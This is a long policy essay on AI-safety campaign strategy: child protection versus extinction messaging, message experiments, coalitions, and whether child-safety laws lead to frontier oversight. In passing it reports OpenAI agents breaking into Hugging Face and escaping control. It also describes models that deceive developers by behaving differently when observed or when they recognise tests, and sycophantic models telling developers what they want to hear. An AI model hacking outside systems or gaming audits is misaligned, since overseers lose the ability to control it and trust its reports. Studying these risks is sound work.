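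*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum by a newcomer to the field, applies this reasoning to data centers and jobs as well as children. It recommends that experts brief legislators about catastrophe while the public hears about harms it can already see, and it does not call for anyone to stop working on extinction.

### The British trial

The best evidence that warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilize people comes from Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements. In a randomized trial in March 2026, the lab tested eleven arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act after reading. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. The arguments covered environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and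 extinction caused by a superintelligent system, according to the lab's summary in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026).

On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. Because the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably scaled the index to the highest-scoring argument, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Over a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is stronger evidence than a stated intention, but that figure combines participants who read different arguments.

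The trial doesn't test the claim about children, because none of the eleven arguments was about children and chatbots. The closest argument, about relationships, did better than the one about extinction but much worse than the one about the environment. In the week when people were angriest about Grok, xAI's chatbot, producing sexualized images, participants wrote about child safety much more often in their open answers. This hints that an argument about children would have scored well. It is also a reason to be cautious about the whole ranking, since a different week's news might have produced a different order.

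The lab reports that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety were. This evidence is weaker than the ranking of arguments, because the lab could assign texts at random but not feelings. People who get angry easily may also be more likely to sign petitions, whatever they have just read. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the same lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act.

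The summary in Waging Nonviolence is also an appeal to donors to fund local campaigns against data centers. It reports that one donor, the Climate Emergency Fund, now directs over a third of its grants for the year to these and other campaigns about AI. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for money to run message experiments, lists the fund among the lab's backers. This may explain why the summary emphasizes the environment so heavily, though it is no reason to think that the lab rigged a randomized trial.

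If campaigners only want the subject that gets the most people to act, the British result favours water, energy and noise over children. Someone who accepts the first premise because of this trial therefore needs other evidence to conclude that campaigns should focus on child protection.

### The American message test

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues report testing 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

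They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages from the 18, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message three times on average, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey. A message scores zero if people pick it as best exactly as often as they pick it as worst. Respondents can't call everything very important, as they could if they rated the messages one by one.

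Messages about jobs scored highest on average, with those about children close behind. The three messages about children also varied least in their scores, so the subject seems to have mattered more than the phrasing. Existential risk scored lowest and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds put it fourth out of six. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, and women responded more strongly than men to those about children. Even people without children ranked the theme of children second.

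The results give little support for campaigning on vulnerable adults, whom the user-protection sense of AI safety also covers. The mental health theme scored poorly. Much of the low score came from one message, in which a speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. A man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbors are spying on him would probably be a much less effective campaign subject than a teenager.

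The timing probably helped the messages about protecting children. Trippenbach and his colleagues ran the survey eight weeks after the Raine family sued OpenAI, and participants in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. If the timing did help, the messages' advantage may shrink as the public forgets these cases, or grow if there is another.

The method also measures only relative strength, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all six would persuade people to call. The ranking can't show how many people a message about extinction would move to act, or whether the gap between it and a message about children is large enough to justify changing strategy. Respondents compared sentences on a screen and guessed which would make them act, without signing or sending anything.

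The result for jobs is a reason to take that last limitation seriously. Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 on the British lab's index of willingness to act, even though job losses are the harm people mention most often without a prompt. The American focus groups may explain why. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be compelling without leading people to act. Parents who blame themselves for what their child does online might respond in the same way. In the Third Way poll, 52% of voters gave parents the main responsibility for keeping children safe online.

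*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after a Belgian man's death in 2023, after the news about Setzer in October 2024, and after the Raine lawsuit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the British safety summit, then rose in late August 2025. This supports the idea that a child's death gets people thinking about rules. But searching takes little effort, the data are worldwide, and other AI stories broke that August, including the one about Meta's chatbot policy. Trippenbach and his colleagues call the data illustrative.

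### Extinction without a crowd

Talk of extinction does persuade some audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, part of a series on science books. Attendees' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand shifted their views more.

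The survey suggests that an evening of explanation can persuade people in a way that a one-sentence message can't. But its respondents already thought the odds were even, so they weren't a cross-section of the public, and it measured beliefs rather than actions. Campaigners who rely on short messages may be testing the extinction argument in the format that suits it least.

The campaign group ControlAI has had some success with legislators in the same way. In December 2024, it began contacting British parliamentarians it didn't know, briefing them one by one on extinction risk and asking them to support binding regulation in public. By May 5, 2026, it reported 125 signatories from several parties, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Three full-time staff did this without a mass movement behind them. Signing a statement is easy for a politician, and Britain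 still had no law on frontier AI. But signatures have not always led to laws in campaigns on children either, as the unfinished federal chatbot bills show.

A campaigner could also keep working on the same risk and tell its story differently. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a 2023 post, reports an experiment in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was fiction set in the future, while the others came from the news. People respond more readily to one person than to statistics, which may be much of the reason why a story about Adam Raine works and a story about everyone dying doesn't. If so, a campaign against engineered weapons could tell the story of one victim of such a weapon and wouldn't need a story about a child. The experiment measured how compelling the stories were, so it has the same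 weakness as the American message test.

### From one concern to the other

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people who join a campaign to protect children will stay involved when it turns to catastrophic risk, and this claim has the least evidence behind it. It could mean that parents who worry about chatbots come to worry about loss of control as well, or that they support rules on frontier AI without ever worrying about it. The second outcome could be enough for a campaigner who needs votes for a bill.

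Neither of the two message studies tested either version. Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigns on everyday harms could also produce protection against catastrophe, but they say this depends on campaigners deliberately connecting the two. They compare this to environmental policy, where air quality, wildlife and energy security began as separate causes and grew together into a lasting agenda called "the environment". They describe the comparison as a heuristic rather than a prediction.

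Focus groups from the summer of 2026 come closer to testing this argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel from moment to moment. The script began with current problems, including harm to kids, jobs, data centers and privacy. It then warned of catastrophe and ended with proposals for regulation. Engagious expected the opening to make the later warnings more credible.

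The approach mostly failed in the first round, in late July. Participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though they had heard about harm to children a few minutes earlier.

For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of how OpenAI's system had broken into Hugging Face, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard about the break-in, many were horrified, and some compared it to *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A real case of an AI system escaping control made catastrophic dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July seem plausible. The script mentioned harm to kids only as one of several current problems, so this round didn't test whether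 the story of a particular child would have worked as well.

The first round gives more support to the weaker version of the claim. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported six specific policies, including tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, a kill switch and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives mistrusted "more regulation" in general but would grudgingly accept particular measures. This helps a campaign that wants rules, but it also weakens the reason for leading with children, since people who already like a kill switch may not need to hear about chatbots first.

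The focus groups can't show how much opening with present-day harms helped, because no group heard the warnings without hearing about those harms first. The two scripts also differed in more than one way, since the second openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research.

The randomized experiment that would test the distraction argument would give one group a chatbot story and the other an unrelated story. It would also test this claim if both groups were then asked to sign a petition for rules on frontier models. The experiment would be fairly cheap, since Social Change Lab's funding request put the cost of recruiting about 1,600 participants at $13,175.

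Some people who join a campaign about visible harms won't come to worry about extinction. One reader agreed with the case for leading with visible harms because they thought extinction risk was wildly exaggerated. They would join a movement about the damage AI does now but not one focused only on extinction, which they thought would help the companies advertise their products. This person would add to the movement's numbers but would probably object the first time its leaders asked for a law about superintelligence.

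### The London march

People who favor a broad coalition can point to a march in London in February 2026. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of frontier AI, organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. One of Pull the Plug's founders had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. About 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, compared with a few dozen at PauseAI's previous protest.

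*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a success in uniting "historically opposed" camps, with both represented in equal numbers. Transformer reported that the speakers ranged from PauseAI's leaders, who talked about extinction, to an academic who had won a class action against Apple and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's offices, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether it trusted the companies to protect jobs, data and children. Marchers often mentioned water use and data centers, and organizers cited support from a group that was holding protests against data centers that weekend.

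The climate movement is the usual model for this strategy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says it rallied a patchwork of groups by connecting immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Burning fuel causes both traffic pollution and global warming, so a rule that reduces one often reduces the other. The same technology underlies a chatbot's conversations with a lonely teenager and a model's ability to design a pathogen, but a filter that makes those conversations safer does not reduce that ability.

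Some advocates compare turnout. Three hundred people came to the biggest protest about extinction from AI, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because signing a petition is easier than marching in February and the signers were defending their own town. But the comparison does show that people are much easier to organize around a specific council decision.

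### Whose money

Campaign money gives both sides a reason to seek allies. Leading the Future, a super PAC aligned with OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has $125 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes the new AI super PACs as copying the cryptocurrency industry's strategy to elect legislators who would rather not regulate. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action to help counter Leading the Future.

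A campaign with less money depends more on volunteers, so it has a practical reason to choose a subject that moves people. But the super PAC Leading the Future also promises to protect children. Hardly any voter opposes that, so the promise carries little risk for the group and doesn't distinguish its candidates from anyone else's. Campaigners who lead with child protection may find that their opponents agree with their advertisements and disagree only about the bill.

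Anthropic's role also complicates the coalition. The company builds the kind of model that people worried about catastrophe want to restrain, and it sells to the public. Some of its critics will see the donation as sincere and others as an attempt to get rules it can accept. Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, was one of the plaintiffs that sued Anthropic in November 2026, so a broad coalition could easily include one organization that Anthropic funds and another that is suing it. Child-safety groups face a similar choice about OpenAI, whose partnership with Common Sense Media in California split them in early 2026.

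### Allies who mean different things

"We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down," PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the London marchers. They agreed on those two words but wanted different policies. PauseAI wants an international halt to frontier development. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should develop, and an assembly might well vote against a halt. A musician at the march wanted a license system that would allow only legitimate uses of AI, but it would not limit how powerful a model a company could build.

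This is a conflationary alliance, meaning that its members use the same phrase but understand it differently. Such alliances are easy to form because nobody has to give anything up at the start, but they come under strain when somebody drafts a law. For example, the federal preemption bills include exemptions for children, so a parents' group could accept a bill that a group worried about bioweapons would have to fight.

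Supporters of a broad coalition reply that allies don't need to share beliefs if they share a demand. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, farmers, residents and Extinction Rebellion campaigners opposed a Meta data center for different reasons, including its size, its use of scarce renewable energy, and the secrecy of the negotiations. They lost the council vote in December 2021, but Meta abandoned the project the following July, Waging Nonviolence reports. The magazine advises organizers to recruit church groups, local businesses and sports clubs, because tech companies prepare for their usual opponents but not for these groups.

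The campaign against Meta in Zeewolde is a good argument for coalitions with a single demand. Everyone in it wanted Meta to stay away, so they all won when it did. The nearest equivalent in the AI debate was the 2025 campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws. "Make AI safe" gives a coalition no such point at which all its members have won, since the parents in it might consider the job done when chatbots stop flirting with children. A coalition that wants to last beyond one fight would probably have to agree in advance on a bill that has something for each member, and on what none of them will trade away.

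### The charge of bad faith

Campaigners who lead with children invite the accusation that they are using grieving families to promote something else. The Engagious script, for example, opens with a list of problems that includes harm to kids, but none of the six measures at the end is specifically about children. A mother moved by the opening could support all six and find that none of them would change what a chatbot says to her son. She might reasonably feel used, and so might the child-safety groups whose cause featured in the opening.

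People on each side of the AI debate already accuse the other of raising one danger to hide another, and AI companies could repeat the accusation. A campaign that talks about teenagers in public and superintelligence in private would confirm it. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that industry could answer such a campaign by calling all concern about AI a moral panic.

One reply, made in the LessWrong post, is that the harm to children is real and worth preventing for its own sake. The post treats protection from catastrophe as a hoped-for extra, and says that safer products for children would be a good result without it. That position is sincere, but hard to accept for somebody who thinks extinction is likely. They should regard a year spent on chatbots with no effect on frontier AI as mostly lost, and it would be odd to tell colleagues otherwise.

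The argument ends by offering campaigners two courses, and the charge of bad faith is stronger against one than the other. Campaigners who join a child-safety group, work for its bills and say openly that they also worry about catastrophe are doing what allies normally do. Those who use the child-safety story without supporting the bills have no such defense. Openness will put off some parents, who won't want an ally who thinks AI might kill everyone, but child-safety groups would rather learn of that belief before the campaign than from an opponent during it.

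### Polarization

Campaigners usually regard children as the safest subject because voters of both parties care about them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives this as a reason that messages about protecting children did well, and the 22-to-0 committee vote for the GUARD Act supports that explanation. By contrast, messages about weapons of mass destruction did well mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and messages about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34.

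A coalition can lose that advantage because of who else joins it. The London march brought together climate activists, artists and critics of corporate power. The conservative family groups that visited the White House in June 2026 seem unlikely to have marched with them, although both wanted limits on the same companies. If campaigners present child protection alongside climate change and inequality, conservative parents may decide that the whole agenda belongs to the other party. American climate policy became partisan in this way over about two decades, and people who cite the climate movement as a model for AI safety tend to mention its marches more than this division.

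Anger increases the risk. If a campaign relies on anger to make people act, it has an incentive to keep its supporters angry, and angry supporters tend to want somebody to blame. Sympathy for children doesn't prevent this. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, students led enormous protests, but Congress remained divided along party lines and did little to restrict guns.

Supporters of a broad coalition answer that AI differs from guns, which have a constitutional amendment and decades of party loyalty behind them. Opposition to data centers already crosses party lines. Supporters would also talk to one audience about chips and China and to another about chatbots. Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting control of chips, and that most of the conservative men who feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained supported a binding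 international agreement. Addressing audiences separately can keep people from both parties in the coalition, but it can also leave them with nothing in common except a phrase.

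## The argument that child-protection rules can lead to broader oversight

Campaigners who focus first on protecting children hope that worried parents will come to support laws about catastrophe, but another argument for child protection doesn't depend on parents changing their minds. Regulators who want to make chatbots safe for children need legal tools such as tests before release, outside audits, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, liability and a duty of care. People worried about catastrophe want the same tools for the most powerful models, so a legislature that creates them for children may have already written much of the law needed for those models.

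Child-protection rules could lead to broader oversight directly or through institutions. A rule would reduce catastrophic risk directly if a company that had to test its model for harm to children also found other dangers. It would help through institutions if it produced trained auditors, officials who can read an audit report, and court rulings that lawyers can cite later. The rule could still help through institutions even if a test for self-harm content detected nothing else.

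### Car seats and age gates

Transformer presented the argument in an article in late 2025, soon after California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a children's chatbot bill that had already lost its audit clause. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, compared AI models to car seats. A company that builds a new child seat has to test it, and can't sell it if the child flies through the window. Weiss thought that testing products for harms and ways to prevent them would benefit adults too. The article suggests that such broad testing could help with loss of control and with models that assist weapon makers, but it doesn't cite a study or experiment that shows this.

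Car seats have to be proven safe before they are sold, and people worried about catastrophe want the same for AI, because they can't wait for the first accident to learn from it. The public seems to accept this requirement for children's products at least, since 78% of people in the UK want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. The tests are harder to copy. A crash test can settle most of the question of whether a car seat is safe, because the seat does one job and everyone agrees on what failure looks like. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and testing one shows little about the rest.

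Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's lives online, told Transformer that regulators can either target particular harms or regulate how companies build products. She prefers the second approach, usually called safety by design, because it can cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. She also pointed out that flattery manipulates adults as well as children, so limiting it would protect everyone. Her distinction helps predict which child-protection rules could extend to other risks. A ban on sexual conversation with minors covers only that harm, while a duty to look for risks before release can apply to any risk that somebody knows how to look for.

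Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, was more cautious. He worried about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk in a different way. Ideally, he said, federal law would require frontier companies to be open about their safety and security practices and to have them audited, with risks to children as one subject within that system. The argument assumes the opposite order, in which rules for children come first and lead to general ones.

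Leicht makes the most detailed case against limiting protections to children. Writing after the Raine lawsuit, when OpenAI had promised parental controls and automatic age detection, he argued that separate rules for minors would fail. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or pester their parents for an adult login. When Louisiana restricted pornography sites, users moved to less responsible sites, and when Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from, rose sharply. Products made only for children can also be worse than the main version, because companies give them less attention and parents trust the label.

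Leicht concludes that age limits "really work nowhere", which is too strong. He gives no figures for how many children such limits stop, and a limit that kept out half of all twelve-year-olds would still do some good. His argument about blame is better. Once a legislature has passed an age limit, a company can respond to any new tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. Companies can already give this answer under California's SB 243, since its limits on sexual material apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. Leicht expected companies to support narrow rules for this reason, and OpenAI's first ballot proposal in December 2025, which largely repeated SB 243, fits that prediction.

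Leicht sees a teenager's suicide as an extreme case of a general problem: chatbots are becoming very persuasive, and people of all ages increasingly rely on them. He argues that a fix for children alone would hide this problem by removing its most visible victims. He therefore wants legislators to use the rare moment of attention to write wider rules for frontier AI. He warns that rules built around today's chat windows may soon be useless, and that companies can easily train for simple measures of success without making their products safer. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the first warning, because the agents that carried it out were not chatting with anyone.

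His own proposal is a regulatory market, in which legislators set the goals and license private organizations to check that companies meet them. He recommends strict private governance of this kind mainly for near-term harms. He is less sure about long-term risks and doesn't claim that the approach would work for them. Others have tried to extend it to catastrophic risks through the FRONTIER Act, under which federally licensed organizations would judge developers' safeguards.

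### The sceptical view

In *On AI and Children* (Foundation for American Innovation, January 2026), Dean W. Ball considers child safety rules for AI broadly sensible because children's minds are more vulnerable than adults'. He counted dozens of such bills in the states in 2025 and expected well over a hundred in 2026. But he thinks the subject also attracts people with other purposes. He writes that some are merely self-interested, while others are fighting AI more broadly and see child safety as a "useful entry point". He also objects to sweeping statements, such as "AI is harmful for children", that make it easier to use child safety for other purposes.

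The charge applies more to some provisions than to others. A clause that protects employees who report a danger to children is good whatever its sponsor privately hopes for. A reporting duty based on the computing power used in training helps no child, so it needs its own justification, and a sponsor who defends it by talking about teenagers deserves Ball's suspicion. One test is whether a provision would still make sense if catastrophic risk did not exist.

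Ball adds that legislators also wrote much of the early law of the internet with children in mind, so the new bills should not be surprising. That history is also a useful precedent for judging whether child-protection rules lead to broader oversight, and it suggests that a law for children can stand alone for decades. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. The act gave the Federal Trade Commission rules to enforce, and companies learned to ask users whether they were at least 13. More than 25 years later, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for adults. California passed one in 2018, but it grew out of a ballot campaign about consumer data.

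### What an audit for self-harm content would find

Weiss's claim depends on whether testers who look for one danger would notice another. The table compares three audits of the same model.

| Question | What the auditor does | What counts as a good result | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot encourage self-harm? | Poses as a troubled teenager in many conversations and reads the replies | It declines and refers the user to help | An ordinary account |
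| Could the model help someone build a biological weapon? | Has specialists judge whether its help goes beyond what a person could find alone | It lacks the knowledge, or its safeguards survive determined attempts to defeat them | A version that doesn't refuse, plus experts and sensitive reference material |
| Does the model deceive its developers? | Compares its behavior when it seems to expect observation with its behavior when it doesn't | No unexplained difference | Records of its reasoning and training, and sometimes its internal workings |

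The first audit would almost certainly miss biological knowledge. Testers posing as lonely fifteen-year-olds wouldn't ask how to culture a pathogen, and an auditor trained in adolescent psychology couldn't judge the answer. A self-harm audit also measures what the product does in ordinary use, so a refusal counts as a success. For biological weapons, it matters more what the model could do if someone stole it or talked it out of refusing, and a refusal is little evidence of that.

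Deceptive behavior is even harder to detect this way, because a model that recognizes tests could pass the child-safety audit by behaving well with the pretend teenager, then treat real children differently. Methods for catching this come from research on loss of control, so a child-safety auditor would gain more from that research than the researchers would gain from the audit.

Some findings from child-protection audits would also apply to other risks. If an auditor discovers that a chatbot's refusals weaken after a hundred messages, the same weakness may help someone who wants a weapon. If the model agrees with whatever a distressed user believes, its developer has probably rewarded it for pleasing people, and a model trained to please may also tell its developers what they want to hear. Either finding would give the developer a reason to investigate further, but the developer could instead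 add a filter for teenagers' accounts and leave the underlying problem in place.

Outsiders can carry out the child-safety audit without a company's cooperation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Common Sense Media did so again in October 2026, when it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The other two audits need access that only the developer or a government can give. A child-safety law that required companies to let auditors in, and protected auditors who reported problems, could help make that access normal, but a law that could be satisfied by tests from an ordinary account would not.

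For audits, the institutional claim is stronger than the direct one, but the children's rules didn't come first. Illinois required outside audits of frontier developers two months before California required child-safety audits through Adam's Law. According to Lau and colleagues, California's laws on AI evaluators and auditors, from the same week as Adam's Law, set up general systems of certification and registration. This combination of general systems and a children's rule is close to what Brundage wanted, though at the state level.

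Leicht's warning about simple measures also applies to the new auditing profession. He thinks today's AI evaluation groups do good work but are far too few and too poorly equipped to do thorough evaluations by a legal deadline. If legislators respond by accepting whatever can be done on time, auditors may end up just measuring the share of replies that contain a hotline number. Auditors used to that kind of work would be poorly prepared to audit a model for dangerous capabilities.

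### Plans, reports, whistleblowers and damages

The same sentence in a statute can require a company to publish its plans for handling both risks to children and risks of mass death, but little of the content of one plan carries over to the other. Plans about children are also easier to check. A journalist can open an account to test a company's claim that its chatbot never flirts with minors, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it has followed its plan for protecting an unreleased model from thieves. Requiring companies to publish their plans may therefore work fairly well without auditors for child safety, but probably not for catastrophic risks.

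Incident reporting can extend beyond child protection because companies can use the same system to find many kinds of dangerous user. Software flags a conversation, a person reviews it, and somebody decides whether to act. The Raine family says that OpenAI's system flagged their son hundreds of times and that nobody acted. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the police. The company later agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. A duty to review and report flagged threats to life would cover the suicidal teenager and the gunman, and might cover someone planning a poisoning. It would not cover a stolen model, a model that anyone can download, or an agent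 that escapes the company's control internally, where there is no user to flag.

Whistleblower protection probably transfers best from child safety to broader oversight. A law against firing people who report a danger need not specify the kind of danger, and those people have expertise that an outside auditor lacks. California's SB 53 protects only employees who work on catastrophic risk, so someone who warns that a companion bot is seducing children would need protection from another law. A broader clause would cover both. Florida's lawyers accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own scientists' warnings before it released GPT-4o, and the New York Times reported in September 2026 that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. The first complaint is mainly about harm to users and the second about control of AI systems, but an employee who raised either would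 need the same protection.

Of the child-protection rules, liability transfers worst to broader oversight, at least if it means damages paid afterwards. Damages deter a company only if somebody survives to sue, can prove the cause and can collect. Families who have lost a child can sometimes do all this, although even they may struggle to collect. Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney opened the bidding for a license to its technology at $20 million and hired much of its staff, so the product may well outlive the company. If lawsuits over individual deaths can contribute to a bankruptcy, no developer could pay the damages from an engineered pandemic. The threat of those damages therefore adds little to the threat of paying for a much smaller disaster.

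### Utah's HB 286

The most complete attempt to use the same tools for both child protection and broader oversight was HB 286, the AI Transparency Act proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who had previously worked at Google. The bill used almost the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast reports that the largest developers would have had to publish a public safety plan, as well as a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

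The bill shows that a law serving both purposes is easy to draft, since it used one list of companies, one agency and one deadline for both. But because the list started from a definition of frontier developers, the bill's child protection plan would have covered companies like OpenAI and Google and missed a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model. Character Technologies, whose chatbot Sewell Setzer used, was almost certainly too small to count. This is why chatbot laws such as SB 243 apply to anyone who offers a companion bot. A legislature that wants to protect children from small companies and everyone from large ones needs two lists, which removes much of the advantage of combining the rules.

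HB 286 passed a Utah House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill". The bill then died in the Senate. The letter probably contributed, although state bills often die without such a letter.

Two months earlier, President Trump's executive order had told his advisers not to recommend overriding state child safety laws. Including a child protection plan in HB 286 didn't get the rest of the bill passed, and the half on frontier AI seems to have caused the plan to fail too. A sponsor who wanted only the child protection plan would have done better to introduce it alone. Fiefia still beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary in June, though many things besides AI affect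 a primary.

If Fiefia tries again in 2027 and Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, federal law would block most of the frontier half of his bill but not the child protection plan. Under Representative Trahan's later outline, the frontier half could also remain in force if it was stricter than the federal law.

### A duty of care for chatbots and for catastrophes

*Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, July 2026) asked Congress to impose a duty of care on developers of chatbots that minors widely use. American negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, and parents have relied on it in their lawsuits. Nonnecke objects that courts act after a child is hurt. She points to the federal laws on motor vehicles and consumer products, which made manufacturers take precautions before anyone sued, and she argues that safety ratings led car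 makers to compete on safety. Some critics fear for small companies, and she replies that courts would judge a startup by what a reasonable startup would do.

Senator Blackburn's AI bill, like the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, contains a duty of care, but hers applies specifically to chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to show that they have met such a duty by evaluating their products' safety for minors and publishing the results. It cites a survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI and 24% used it daily.

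Senators then discussed applying the same idea to catastrophes. On September 11, 2026, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described talks between Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the negotiations. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government might also be able to block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and President Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign such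 a bill.

The sequence looks as if a tool for protecting children was later applied to catastrophic risks, and some of the same people worked on both issues. Cruz had introduced the CHATBOT Act in April. Maria Cantwell, who had attacked the House's weaker package on children's safety, also contributed to the September talks. But Reuters attributes the pressure on Congress to agents that hacked outside systems and to researchers who had issued warnings on leaving AI companies. The concept is also much older than the chatbot debate, so senators could have taken it from negligence law without help from child-safety advocates. The evidence supports little more than the possibility that the chatbot bills made the concept more familiar.

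A duty of care is harder to apply to a catastrophe, because there is no agreed standard for what is reasonable. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean in the Senate proposal. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

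In a case involving a chatbot and a suicidal teenager, a developer can estimate the probability of harm (P) from its own records, and a jury can form a view of the size of the loss (L). Suppose a new model might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. An expert who puts the probability at one in a thousand would require precautions costing up to $10 billion, while one who puts it at one in ten million would stop at $1 million. People who study catastrophic risk commonly disagree this much, so under the formula almost any company could call its precautions reasonable and almost any critic could call them negligent.

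This may be why the negotiators supplemented the duty with auditors, a requirement to provide proof on demand and a power to block releases. Those additions let an official decide before harm occurs, rather than a jury afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal for chatbots is similar in part, since it requires evaluations and public results. But once a duty of care includes specific tests, the tests matter more than the duty, and a test for self-harm content misses the same things whichever law requires it.

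### Florida against OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing any new AI model without guardrails and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His request went further than any frontier AI law. California, New York and Illinois all let a company train and release a model on its own judgment. Florida had no comparable law, and Uthmeier relied on a pending lawsuit.

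The lawsuit began with harm connected to ChatGPT's users, though some victims had never used it. In the spring of 2026, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six. On June 1, Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, weakened users' critical thinking and addicted minors. Its ten counts are based on ordinary law, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and it asks the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers.

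The state's complaint mentions extinction in only one paragraph, in the section on defective design. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI and Altman released their product despite knowing that it could, "according to them", cause harm up to and including the extinction of humanity. The next paragraph turns to self-harm and violence, which the lawyers call more immediate dangers. The state seeks damages, fines and limits on collecting children's data, among other remedies, but does not ask the court to halt new models.

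The case changed between June and September, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. A federal judge also returned Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI to state court after finding that federal law did not completely preempt the state's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

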